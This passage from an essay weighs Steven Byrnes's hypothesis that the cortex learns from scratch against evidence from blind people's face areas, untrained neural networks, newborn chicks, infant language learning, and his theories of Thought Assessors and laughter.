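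People born blind have a face area even though they have never seen a face. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (2020), Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues gave volunteers in a scanner 3D-printed models of faces and other objects to touch. Fifteen were blind from birth and 15 were sighted, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*. Touching a face activated the same part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, in both groups. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) found that sounds associated with faces, bodies, scenes and objects produced distinct responses in 14 people born blind.

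This result can be reconciled with the experiment with monkeys if the connections determine where a face area can form and some kind of experience with faces is necessary to form it. The blind volunteers' face area could have learned from touch and hearing, as a blind person's body area could. The monkeys had far less experience of faces through any sense. The senior researcher, Nancy Kanwisher, told MIT News that the result shows visual input isn't necessary for the area, though it probably still plays a role in sighted people.

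### Face and number units without training

A cell that responds to faces in a newborn's cortex would not necessarily prove innate knowledge. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it pictures of faces and other things. They found units that responded more to faces, although the network had never learned anything.

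*Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021) found that some units in the same kind of network respond most to a particular number of dots. The paper traced this to simpler units in earlier layers, some of which respond more as the number of dots grows and others less. Suppose one unit's response rises from 1 to 4 as the number of dots goes from one to four, and then stays at 4. A second unit's response is 4 for up to four dots, then falls steadily to 0 at eight. A third unit that adds the two responses gives 5 for one dot, 8 for four and 4 for eight, so it responds most to four dots. Random weights will produce some combinations like this in a large enough network.

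These units carry information, and Baek's group used their face units to pick out faces, but they did so by training a classifier on pictures they had already sorted into faces and other things. A network with different random weights would have different face units. Like the fly with its randomly connected Kenyon cells, an animal with such a cortex would have to learn which signals matter.

As in the fly, the total response could still be useful without learning if faces reliably changed it regardless of the weights. Whether real cortex has such a bias is an open question, and the answer might differ between faces and something simple, like the number of objects in view.

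A network can also develop units selective for one category by learning about others. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training set. The trained network still developed a group of face-selective units, though a less specialised one than usual, and had no significant difficulty recognising faces. The macaques raised without seeing faces developed no face patch, so AlexNet is a poor predictor of how a monkey's cortex will develop. But a cell that is selective for faces at birth could result from retinal waves or chance.

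### An experiment that could decide

The best test would control the activity available for the visual cortex to learn from before birth or eye opening, and then measure whether the cortex is useful. Mice or ferrets would be suitable. In one group, the experimenters would leave the retinal waves alone. In a second, they would replace the waves with artificial ones of the same strength whose fronts always lay at one angle, such as vertical. In a third, they would prevent patterned activity from reaching the cortex while keeping the cells alive. These interventions would have to begin when the first signals arrive, earlier than Chapman and Stryker's drug or Weliky and Katz's pulses.

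When the animals first saw light, the experimenters would record which angles their neurons preferred. If the neurons in the second group mostly preferred vertical edges, they would have learned this from the artificial waves. If all three groups had a normal range of preferences, the waves don't teach the cortex about angles, though that range could still come from random weights.

The experimenters would also briefly switch off the visual cortex while the animals did something useful that nobody had taught them, such as avoiding a drop. If animals from the third group did worse with the cortex off than on, from their first attempts, then their cortex would already have been helping without having learned anything, and Byrnes would be wrong about the visual cortex. If switching it off made no difference, his claim would have passed a test it could easily have failed, but the connections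 might still contain unused knowledge. To look for such knowledge, the experimenters could let the animals see and compare how quickly they learned natural patterns and equally complex artificial ones.

Researchers have done part of this in fish. Van der Molen and colleagues cite an experiment that blocked all neural activity in zebrafish larvae as they developed. Afterwards the larvae still swam to follow moving patterns, as normal larvae do. This is strong evidence that a working visual circuit can grow without learning. But circuits in and near the brainstem can control this kind of swimming, and Byrnes already expects such circuits to work without practice.

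## Innate knowledge and learning from little data

Babies a few months old seem to expect a toy that goes behind a screen to still be there. Many psychologists think children know such things too early, and after seeing too little, to have started without any knowledge. Researchers can now test part of this argument by giving an artificial learner roughly the experience of a child or a chick and measuring how much it learns.

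### What the opponents believe

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known defender of "core knowledge". *Modelling Infant Development* (O'Doherty, 2026) describes this as the view that infants are born with knowledge in areas that were important in evolution, and that later skills build on this knowledge. Objects are the standard example. Spelke thinks that babies have an innate system for picking out objects and keeping track of them, so they don't have to learn that objects exist.

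Cosmides and Tooby, who posit many more special-purpose devices in the mind than Spelke does, argue that a general learner has no general standard of success. A good choice of food and a good choice of mate have nothing obvious in common, so a learner needs a separate standard for each. They also point out that some useful rules can't be learned from experience. For example, no one can observe enough births to work out that the children of siblings are more often unhealthy, yet most people feel no sexual desire for their siblings.

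Byrnes can accept most of this. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the standards of success, and an aversion to mating with siblings could start there too. He disagrees with Cosmides and Tooby when they put the devices in the cortex.

Pinker criticises the connectionists more directly in the fifth chapter of *The Blank Slate*. He argues that simple networks which learn associations have trouble with ordinary thoughts, such as who did what to whom, and that modellers often succeed by building suitable structure into a network beforehand. The first argument resembles Marcus's, and today's language models have weakened it in the same way. Byrnes can accept the second argument because he counts such structure as architecture.

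Brenden Lake, Tenenbaum and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that children have "start-up software", which includes an intuitive theory of how objects move and another of what people want. They wanted engineers to give machines something similar. They left open whether babies are born with these theories or learn them very early. Their view conflicts with Byrnes's only if the theories are in the cortex before any learning.

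Supporters of evolutionary pretraining don't need separate devices or theories, only useful starting weights in the newborn cortex.

### The argument they share

These views have different histories, but a similar argument supports all of them:

1. Children and young animals know a good deal at an early age.
2. A general-purpose learner could not have acquired this knowledge from the experience they have had.
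3. If an animal has knowledge that it could not have learned, it inherited that knowledge.
4. So some of what they know is innate.

Even if the argument is sound, the inherited knowledge could be anywhere in the brain. To use the argument against Byrnes, an opponent also has to show that the knowledge is in the cortex, striatum or cerebellum.

Byrnes treats every early ability as a test of his hypothesis. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he says that if the cortex does something useful, we should be able to explain how it learned to, and that an ability nobody could explain this way would suggest he is wrong. He has spent years looking for such explanations, and says his success is the main reason for his confidence, ahead of the evidence about newborns, the uniformity of the cortex or random wiring. His success is hard for anyone else to weigh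 as evidence. Byrnes is right that his assumptions rule out many explanations, so he could have failed to find any that worked. But a clever theorist can often think of some way a brain could have learned something, and the explanation may still be false.

The poverty of the stimulus is the claim that children's experience is too limited to explain what they know. The linguist Noam Chomsky made it famous with examples from grammar. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", but that would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, which depends on the structure of the sentence. Chomsky thought that children hear very few sentences that could teach them the difference,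 yet they don't make this mistake. He concluded that they never seriously consider the simpler rule.

How much experience a learner needs depends on how many possibilities it considers. Suppose a learner starts with 1,048,576 possible rules, all equally likely, and each observation can answer one yes-or-no question. An observation can at best rule out half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs at least 20 observations to find the right one (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A learner that considers only 16 rules may need just four. Its design has already excluded the rest, though it still doesn't know which of the 16 is right. If its design left only one rule, it wouldn't need to learn anything, and we would have to call the rule innate.

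Byrnes allows the cortex to have strong biases of this kind, so the poverty of the stimulus is a problem for his view only if no such bias is enough to make up for it. Chomsky's argument doesn't show that none is enough, because a preference for rules based on structure could be part of the learning algorithm.

### Why evolution might have given the cortex a head start

Jan made an evolutionary version of the argument when he asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex the idea of a slanted edge. He joked that evolution would hardly have left the cortex untrained just to make it easier for us to understand.

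Byrnes replied that random wiring would have prevented a head start. That is a good answer for the fruit fly, but there is no direct evidence of such wiring in most of the neocortex, so Jan's question remains unanswered there. Byrnes could argue instead that newborns have a capable brainstem, which may have been easier for selection to improve than the cortex.

The question also relies on the assumption that selection usually supplies whatever would be useful. It would be useful for human babies to walk on their first day, but they don't. So we can't infer that evolution gave the cortex a head start just because one would help.

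Jan then made the stronger claim that learning from scratch is computationally intractable, meaning that it would take an impossible amount of computing. Byrnes answered that he had written a convolutional network that started with random weights and ran on his laptop. He guessed that Jan meant something narrower, that no system that learns from scratch could become generally intelligent with a practical amount of computing. He saw no reason to believe this either, because people have thought of only a tiny fraction of the possible learning algorithms.

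Jan admitted that he had overstated his case, but he still thought that a brain has too much to learn in too little time to do so without some innate knowledge.

Byrnes argues in the other direction. People invented quantum mechanics, which is completely unlike anything our ancestors had to deal with, so evolution can't have prepared us for it specifically. He can see how a learner might get there by relying on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, but not how a huge collection of special-purpose devices would. This is a good reason to think that the cortex includes a powerful general learner. It isn't much evidence about how that learner starts out, because the physicists who developed quantum mechanics had decades of experience, and any help they had as newborns would have made little difference by then.

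### Chicks that have seen one object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls, so the researchers control nearly everything the chick sees. A young chick imprints on a moving object it sees early in life, normally its mother, which means it forms an attachment to the object and tries to stay close to it. When the two screens show different objects, the researchers can tell by where the chick spends its time which one it takes to be the object it imprinted on.

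*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 35 chicks spent their first week with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick chose between that object and an unfamiliar one. The researchers showed the objects from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of which were new to the chick. The chicks recognised their object from the new viewpoints too, even when the picture of the unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen before.

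A week of seeing part of one object seems like very little to learn from. To test whether a general learner could manage it, Pandey and colleagues recreated the chambers in a video game engine. They moved a virtual camera around inside and collected 10,000 pictures from each of the four versions of the chamber. They then trained convolutional networks, starting from random weights, on only these pictures, without labels.

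The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's output. They trained the classifier on labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6%, depending on the network's learning algorithm, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pandey and colleagues also varied the number of layers and tested untrained networks, but they trained the classifier attached to the network in every case.

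| Convolutional network | Correct with random weights | Correct after learning in the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The largest network did well before training and gained only about four points from it. Its layout made the classifier's job easier, much as random wiring can make it easier to learn to tell smells apart. The four-layer network is better evidence for learning because it began close to chance. It learned by treating pictures taken within about 300 milliseconds of each other as views of the same thing. Transformers, whose design doesn't favour neighbouring pixels, also learned to recognise the object this way, although they did somewhat worse than the convolutional networks.

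The classifier was trained with labels on pictures of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and saw the unfamiliar object only in the tests. Pandey and colleagues therefore tried a version without labels. They trained an extra network to redraw each picture from the frozen network's output, using only pictures from the chick's first week. If the system redraws the familiar object more accurately than a new one, it has in a sense recognised it. On average, this happened with the convolutional networks and with three of the four sizes of transformer.

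So a learner that starts with random weights can learn to recognise an object from new angles in a chick's very bare surroundings. These surroundings also provide more to learn from than it seems. Pandey and colleagues assume that an animal takes in about ten images a second, or some three million in a week if it sleeps half the time. Their largest training set, 80,000 images, corresponds to only about four hours of a chick's life. They also trained networks on video from cameras that adults wore during their daily activities, and on the whole these networks did about as well as those trained on images from the chamber. For this task, many views of one object were apparently about as useful as views of many objects.

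This refutes the claim that the task is impossible for a general learner, but it doesn't show that chicks learn in the same way. A chick could hatch with useful connections that the networks lacked, and it may also have learned something inside the egg. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) reports that when transformers were trained on simulated retinal waves, their early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes. If chicks learn from their own retinal waves, they could hatch with an advantage that they didn't inherit.

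### When the machine has to act

Artificial learners did much worse when they had to control their own movement. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) tested artificial agents in copies of the chicks' surroundings. The agents used reinforcement learning and had to become attached to the object as well as learn to recognise it. They developed a rudimentary form of imprinting, but only 5% of them came to recognise their object from new viewpoints, compared with 87% of the chicks.

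The agents' failure could mean that chicks have a head start, as Jan might argue, but it could equally mean that the agents had a poor learning algorithm or poor rewards. A chick doesn't have to work out that staying near its mother is a good idea, because it has a drive to do so, which Byrnes would put in the brainstem or hypothalamus. The failure shows that one particular combination of learner, reward and experience isn't enough. It would support innate knowledge in the cortex only if researchers added some useful starting weights, changed nothing else, and found that the agents then matched the chicks.

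### Objects that go out of sight

Object permanence is the expectation that things continue to exist when we can't see them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies lack it until they are eight or nine months old, because younger babies don't search for a hidden toy. Later researchers gave babies easier reaching tasks or measured where they looked, and found signs of it within the first few months. By then, though, a baby has seen many things go out of sight and come back, so it could have learned to expect this.

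Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks without that experience. For four days, the chicks lived with one virtual object in an otherwise empty virtual room, where nothing could hide it. Then two screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near the correct screen. In a harder test, a screen slid in front of the object and then moved away with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chicks followed the correct screen.

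In a second experiment, Wood and colleagues tried to teach some chicks the opposite. For four chicks, the object always came back from behind the screen where it had gone, and for another four it always came back from behind the other screen, as if it had jumped there unseen. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and each chick watched thousands of these events. In the tests, all eight chicks waited at the screen the object had gone behind.

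With only four chicks, there was a 1 in 16 chance that all of them would prefer the screen that the object went behind if each had preferred one of the two screens by chance. But the researchers tested each chick many times, and each one's preference was much too consistent to be chance.

The chicks can't have learned object permanence from seeing objects disappear and return. Spelke, a co-author of the paper, could reasonably claim this as support for core knowledge. The result is harder to reconcile with a cortex that starts with useful weights and then adjusts them to fit experience, because thousands of consistent examples should have changed those weights. Wood and colleagues suggest that the expectation forms before hatching and that the circuit then stops learning. They propose that it comes from retinal waves, which are compact shapes that move along continuous paths, together with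 a rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire in close succession. The expectation would then be innate in the ordinary sense, but the chick's brain would still have learned it from scratch in the egg.

In *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024), Byrnes accepts that a bias in the chick's learning algorithm or training on retinal waves could explain the results. He says he doesn't know whether thousands of examples over four days is a lot or a little. But he guesses that the chicks rely on a fixed circuit in the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, rather than a learning algorithm.

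He imagines a map in the tectum that covers everything in view. For each place on the map, the circuit keeps a running estimate of how likely it is that something there is worth approaching. New sights raise or lower the estimate. When part of the scene moves, the circuit moves the estimate along with it. If the object then goes behind a screen, the estimate stays high there, so the chick goes to that screen. The same rule would explain the harder test, because when the screen slides away, the circuit moves the estimate with it. Since the rule doesn't change with experience, a chick that has seen thousands of impossible jumps will still go to the same screen.

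This explanation fits the results well, but Byrnes came up with it to account for them, and he calls his post quick and poorly researched. He couldn't easily find out whether the colliculus can shift such a map. The chicks also remembered the right screen for about a minute, which seems a long time for a circuit best known for turning the eyes.

Byrnes would have to explain one effect of experience. Wood and colleagues mention that chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place have poorer object permanence. He could say that these chicks never learned to recognise their object properly, and so had less reason to look for it. This fits a report by Pandey and colleagues that chicks raised with jerkily moving objects have trouble even with simple tests of colour and shape.

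A reader of Byrnes's post suggested an experiment that might help show whether the chick keeps track of its object or just follows movement. The chick's object would go behind one screen, and then a different object would come out from there and go behind the other. The reader expected the chick to pay more attention to the second screen than it would if nothing had come out. A simple circuit that follows movement might make this mistake, but an animal that knew its own object hadn't moved should not. It would also be useful to silence the chick's pallium, the part of its brain that corresponds to our cortex, during the ordinary test. If the chick still went to the correct screen, its object permanence would probably not depend on the pallium.

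### What one child sees and hears

Babies can learn quickly from very little speech. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up words with no pauses between them. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same syllable, but any of three syllables could follow the end of a word. Afterwards the babies could tell the words from other combinations of the same syllables, apparently because they had noticed which syllables predicted the next one. This makes a child's small amount of data seem less of an obstacle to learning from scratch, though it doesn't show what a newborn cortex contains.

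Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a network the meanings of words from the experience of a single child, who wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. According to O'Doherty, the researchers used 61 hours of this video, which gave them 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, 61 hours is less than 1% of its waking time over those months. CLIP, another network that connects pictures with words, learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web.

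The network turned each frame and each utterance into its own list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less alike if they didn't. To see why this can teach a word, suppose the floor is visible in 90% of all frames and also in 90% of the frames in which someone says "ball". The word is then no clue to whether the floor is visible. But if a ball is visible in 5% of all frames and in 60% of those in which someone says "ball", a ball is 12 times as likely to be visible in those frames than in frames overall, and the network can learn this link without any prior idea of balls.

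The network learned to match some common words to pictures of the right things. A learner without innate concepts can therefore learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. But the network had advantages over the child. It received the speech as a transcript, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound. And the words were names for visible things, which are much easier to learn this way than "think" or "because".

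O'Doherty points out that nobody compared the network's vocabulary with that of the child who wore the camera, so we don't know whether the two learned the same words or made the same mistakes. She describes a project that would record as much as possible of one child's waking life, scan that child's brain throughout infancy, and track which nouns the child knows.

There is even some evidence that poor data can help. Newborns have blurred vision, and O'Doherty describes research in which artificial networks that began with blurred pictures learned to combine information from larger parts of an image and became better at recognising faces. People born with cataracts who gained their sight later missed this blurred stage, and they have lasting trouble with how the parts of a face fit together. Someone who argues that a baby's experience is too poor to learn from therefore can't simply assume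 that sharper and more plentiful pictures would be better.

### Physics from videos

Psychologists often test babies' understanding of physics by showing them something impossible, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. If the babies look at it longer than at a similar possible event, the psychologists conclude that it surprised them. AI researchers can do the same with a network that predicts what comes next in a video, by checking whether its predictions are less accurate when the event is impossible.

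Some networks can detect physically impossible events after training only on ordinary videos. Predicting abstract features that the network has learned, rather than every pixel, seems to help. Other networks divide each scene into objects before making predictions, and one team found that what its network learned about physics depended heavily on this division. So at least some physical expectations can be learned, but the design of the learner matters a great deal.

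Byrnes's and Spelke's views are hard to tell apart when applied to a network designed to divide every scene into objects. If all its weights are random at first and its predictions are useless, it learns from scratch by Byrnes's definition, yet Spelke could fairly say that its designers gave it core knowledge of objects. Wood and colleagues combine the two descriptions when they call object permanence "a core inductive bias for visual perception". The views still differ, because a newborn cortex that could already use this division to do something useful would contradict Byrnes's view but not Spelke's.

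### Why languages resemble each other

Many linguists think that all human languages share certain features, and some explain this by innate knowledge of grammar. Others doubt that there are many such features. Byrnes takes no side on that question, but suggests that any shared features exist because languages have to suit the cortex. In his view, the cortex's learning algorithm stores and combines patterns in particular ways. People would find it hard to learn or use a language that didn't fit the algorithm, so the language would change or die out. Shared features would then be clues to how the algorithm works.

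Byrnes's suggestion is reasonable, since children in every generation have to learn the language. But it doesn't explain why only humans have complex language. He guesses that an older part of the brain detects the sound of human speech and marks it as important to learn, and that human cortex may also have somewhat different connections or settings. He says he hasn't looked into the evidence for either.

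Large language models learn from far more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't show whether children need innate knowledge of grammar. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, limits training data to 100 million words, which is closer to what a child has heard by early adolescence. If a model starts with random weights and masters a rule of grammar within that limit, children don't need innate knowledge of the rule, though they might still have it. If the model fails, the reason might only be that transformers are worse than children at learning from so little data, or that seeing what people are talking about helps children learn.

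## How fixed drives can reach learned concepts

If the cortex has to learn its concepts, Byrnes needs to explain how people come to have feelings about them. Babies have no concept of debt, friendship or professional reputation, but most adults dislike owing money, miss their friends, and feel ashamed when someone they admire catches them in a mistake. According to Byrnes, these feelings ultimately depend on drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain no concept of debt or friends. Something has to connect those drives to patterns that form in the cortex long after the genes have built it.

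### Why genes can't make the connection directly

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Alex Turner (2022) compares genes to engineers who want to give a machine a goal before it has formed the concept that the goal refers to. His main example is the concept of death. Genes help to build the brain in which this concept forms, but they can't specify a circuit that becomes active only when a person thinks about death, just as they can't use a mouse's visual cortex as its bird detector. He draws the same conclusion about circuits for detecting thoughts of cheating on a partner or the belief that someone has higher status.

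Byrnes makes the same argument about popularity and soy sauce in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He says we should assume that the hypothalamus and brainstem have no information about such things unless we can explain how it got there.

In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about why chicks peck. Konrad Lorenz had called pecking innate, but Kuo traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. That dispute is a weak reason to lower the estimate, because it has little bearing on whether genes can locate a concept.

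He also considers whether concepts might form in predictable places, so that a fixed circuit could look for the concept of a person at a certain distance from the areas for edges and shapes. He rejects this because people born blind develop "dramatically different functional areas". The difference is smaller than he suggests, since blind people have areas for faces and bodies in the usual places. A fixed connection could perhaps read the total activity of such an area, as the fly's output neurons do with their randomly wired inputs, and so detect roughly when a person is seeing or thinking about someone.

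But this signal would be the same for a friend and an enemy. Byrnes accepts that the concept of death may form in the same part of the temporal lobe in most people, perhaps to within a millimetre. But a millimetre of cortex contains thousands of neurons, and he sees no reason why the same ones should represent the concept in everybody.

A commenter on Turner's post thought the problem was much easier than Turner did. The commenter argued that the older parts of the brain already control the body's reactions and the cortex learns to predict those reactions, so thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off the old circuits for fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that this process gives genes access to abstract concepts. Byrnes's solution also relies on predicting the reactions of older circuits.

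### A predictor that finds the concept

Byrnes starts *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 4. The short-term predictor* with the simple case of a golfer who often gets hit in the face half a second after someone shouts "Fore!" and soon learns to flinch at the shout. The circuit that learns this has three connections to the rest of the brain. Its context is many signals that might be useful, including some from the cortex. Its output is the command to flinch. Its supervisor is the innate signal that a blow to the face produces, which shows afterwards whether a flinch was needed.

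Byrnes describes the learning only in words, but a standard formula for it is

change in weight = learning rate × prediction error × input.

The prediction is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, and the prediction error is the supervisor's signal minus the prediction. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, the shout is an input of 1, and a blow always follows the shout and produces a supervisor's signal of 1. The weight starts at 0, so the first blow produces an error of 1 and raises the weight to 0.5. Learning then slows down because the error shrinks as the prediction improves. The second error is 0.5, which raises the weight to 0.75, and the third is 0.25, which raises it to 0.875.

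The same formula also separates useful inputs from useless ones. Suppose a man gets letters about his debts, and each one comes with an angry visit from the lender, which sets off an innate alarm signal of 1. His ordinary letters arrive without an alarm. The predictor has one input for his concept of debt and another for his concept of a letter.

| What arrives | Prediction | Alarm signal | New weight for "debt" | New weight for "letter" |
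|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about a debt | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary letter | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Letter about a debt | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary letter | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Letter about a debt | 0.81 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary letter | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

If this continues, the weight for "debt" approaches 1 and the weight for "letter" approaches 0. From then on, thinking about borrowing money is enough to activate the predictor. The genes only had to build the predictor, give it plenty of inputs and connect it to the alarm signal. They did not have to specify which neurons would represent debt, and in another man the predictor could learn the same thing from different neurons.

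Byrnes calls predictors of this kind Thought Assessors when they learn to predict what the hypothalamus and brainstem are about to do. Asterisk reports that he expects to find most of them in the extended striatum, and that there may be hundreds or thousands. One would estimate how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict specific reactions, such as goosebumps, crying or running from a predator. Their outputs go back to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can then react to a thought about debt without containing any information about it.

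Under this formula, if the lender stops visiting, each further letter about a debt produces a negative error, and the man should soon stop worrying. But people often worry about debts for years without anything bad happening. Byrnes proposes that the hypothalamus and brainstem sometimes accept the prediction as correct and send it back as the supervisor's signal. The error is then zero and the weight stays the same. This can explain lasting worries, but the theory also needs a rule for when the older circuits accept a prediction and when they overrule it, because otherwise it could explain a fear whether it lasts or fades.

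A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that genes might also set a few of a Thought Assessor's connections in advance, so that it works a little from birth and then improves. Byrnes mentioned a possible case in the fruit fly, where some output neurons of the mushroom body get signals that seem to bypass the randomly wired layer. He doesn't think the human brain works this way. If it did, he said, the learning-from-scratch hypothesis would be wrong, but this wouldn't affect his conclusions, because nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning.

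Connecting drives to concepts requires a learner with a supervisor, but the learner doesn't have to start out useless. Evidence for Thought Assessors would therefore not rule out evolutionary pretraining. Turner likewise says that genes could lack access to concepts even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch.

### From tickling to jokes

Laughter is one of Byrnes's most detailed examples of how an innate reaction could spread to abstract ideas. *A Theory of Laughter* starts with the popular idea that laughter evolved as a signal of play. Young animals practise fighting and fleeing by playing, and a signal that they aren't serious keeps the play from turning into a real fight. Dogs signal play by bowing, rats by chirping at a pitch too high for people to hear, and chimpanzees by panting when someone tickles or chases them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*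 also discusses a theory that humour came from mock-aggressive play in apes.

Byrnes proposes that a group of neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, triggers laughter when the brain has some evidence that the stakes are high, such as the signals that make the heart beat faster, and at the same time has stronger evidence that the stakes are low. In tickling, the evidence of high stakes comes from an unexpected touch on the neck or another vulnerable place, and the evidence of low stakes comes from being with people one trusts. If a stranger did the same in a dark street, the evidence of low stakes would be missing and the victim would probably scream.

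A baby needs little knowledge to laugh at tickling, because innate circuits can detect the touch. After enough tickling, the child's learned concept of wiggling fingers predicts the startle, so the child may laugh before being touched. Later, words can also trigger alarm. If someone says there is a spider on your back, the brainstem can't interpret the words, but the cortex can, and the amygdala and other pathways pass on a signal that speeds up the heart. In conversation, embarrassment, confusion and broken taboos can also cause a little alarm, while the presence of a familiar friend provides a sense of safety.

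For jokes, Byrnes thinks the two conditions usually come from two thoughts in quick succession. We can switch thoughts several times a second, while bodily arousal takes perhaps a second or two to fade, so the effects of the two thoughts overlap. His example is a joke about a hunter who phones for help because his friend has collapsed. The operator tells him to make sure the friend is dead, and a shot rings out. "Make sure" means "check" in an emergency call, but it can mean "finish the job" to a hunter. A listener who switches between the two readings may feel alarm at one and safety at the other, and laugh.

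Another predictor could learn to anticipate laughter itself. A person might then start laughing even before a joke ends, because the situation resembles others that were funny. People also learn when laughing gets them something they want, which Byrnes attributes to reinforcement learning.

This account explains why so much laughter has nothing to do with jokes. Robert Provine's assistants listened to Americans talking in public and judged only 10% to 20% of the remarks that came just before a laugh to be even remotely humorous. A typical remark was "Can I join you?" The account also explains why people feel afraid when watching films they know are fictional. A predictor that has learned to associate certain sights with danger will respond to them on a screen, whatever the viewer believes.

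But the account is easy to adjust when it meets a counterexample. Byrnes originally included a third condition, evidence of a social situation. Provine had found that people laugh about 30 times more often in company than alone. Byrnes dropped the condition in 2024 because he had come to think that the brainstem often lacks this evidence in autistic people, who do laugh. He also expects to answer some counterexamples by saying that he left out another signal, or that "high stakes" only roughly describes the real signal. He concedes that a reader could fairly call this special pleading.

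No one has identified the neurons in Byrnes's circuit. He says that experiments with tickled rats have not found it, although the Asterisk article gives the impression that they have. Researchers have located an area in the midbrain that helps to produce rat laughter, and he suggests tracing the connections that lead into it. Destroying a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, the parvafox nucleus, made rodents laugh less than a tenth as much. However, experiments that stimulated those cells suggest that they control defence, so the damage may have reduced laughter by removing the sense of danger or by spreading to neighbouring cells.

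After researchers remove a rat's cortex, it still plays much as a normal rat does. This supports Byrnes's claim that the basic circuit lies below the cortex. He could not find direct measurements of whether these rats also laugh. The experiments also don't test the later, learned steps, such as joking, which rats don't do.

### Signals that train the learners

Songbirds provide some evidence that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. According to the Asterisk article, the activity of certain dopamine neurons depends on whether each note moves closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as it has learned it.

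Byrnes's imaginary bird had an innate standard for judging songs, but a real songbird learns part of its standard from a tutor. Its genes can't specify which song the tutor will sing, yet the reward depends on that song. So at least one kind of brain can attach a reward to learned content.

It is less clear that the songbird's brain uses a Thought Assessor to do it. A Thought Assessor needs an innate signal to learn from, and the Asterisk article doesn't identify one that shows the bird when a note matches the tutor's. The brain might instead compare each note directly with a stored memory. If genes determine where the bird stores the tutor's song, a fixed circuit could make that comparison without searching for the right neurons. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no such reserved place for the concept of a friend.

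The fruit fly is better evidence that different signals train different learners. Its brain has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to various combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, its surroundings. Each kind signals to particular compartments of the mushroom body. We would expect this arrangement if the fly had many predictors, each with its own supervisor. But it doesn't show that people have hundreds of such signals, or that any human signal concerns friendship.

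Some evidence connects the hypothalamus with social feelings. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant, so an isolated mouse seeks company and interacts more when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's drive to mate with signs of social contact.

These findings support Byrnes's claim that social drives begin below the cortex. They don't show how such a drive becomes attached to a particular companion, since a mouse could detect company through innate responses to touch or smell. Researchers still need to find a learned connection that predicts the loneliness circuit's activity and affects it when the animal recognises that companion.

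### Do inherited values contradict this?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raises a different objection in *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory. Turner and the computer scientist Quintin Pope developed shard theory from Byrnes's picture of the brain. They think that a person's values are learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, and that fairly simple innate rewards shape them. Miller thinks this is too close to a blank slate, because twin studies find that differences in many values, including political and religious ones, are heritable.

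Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically had little effect. He also puts the heritability of the main personality traits at about 0.4, and thinks these traits partly reflect what a person finds rewarding, so that an outgoing person, for instance, finds company more rewarding.

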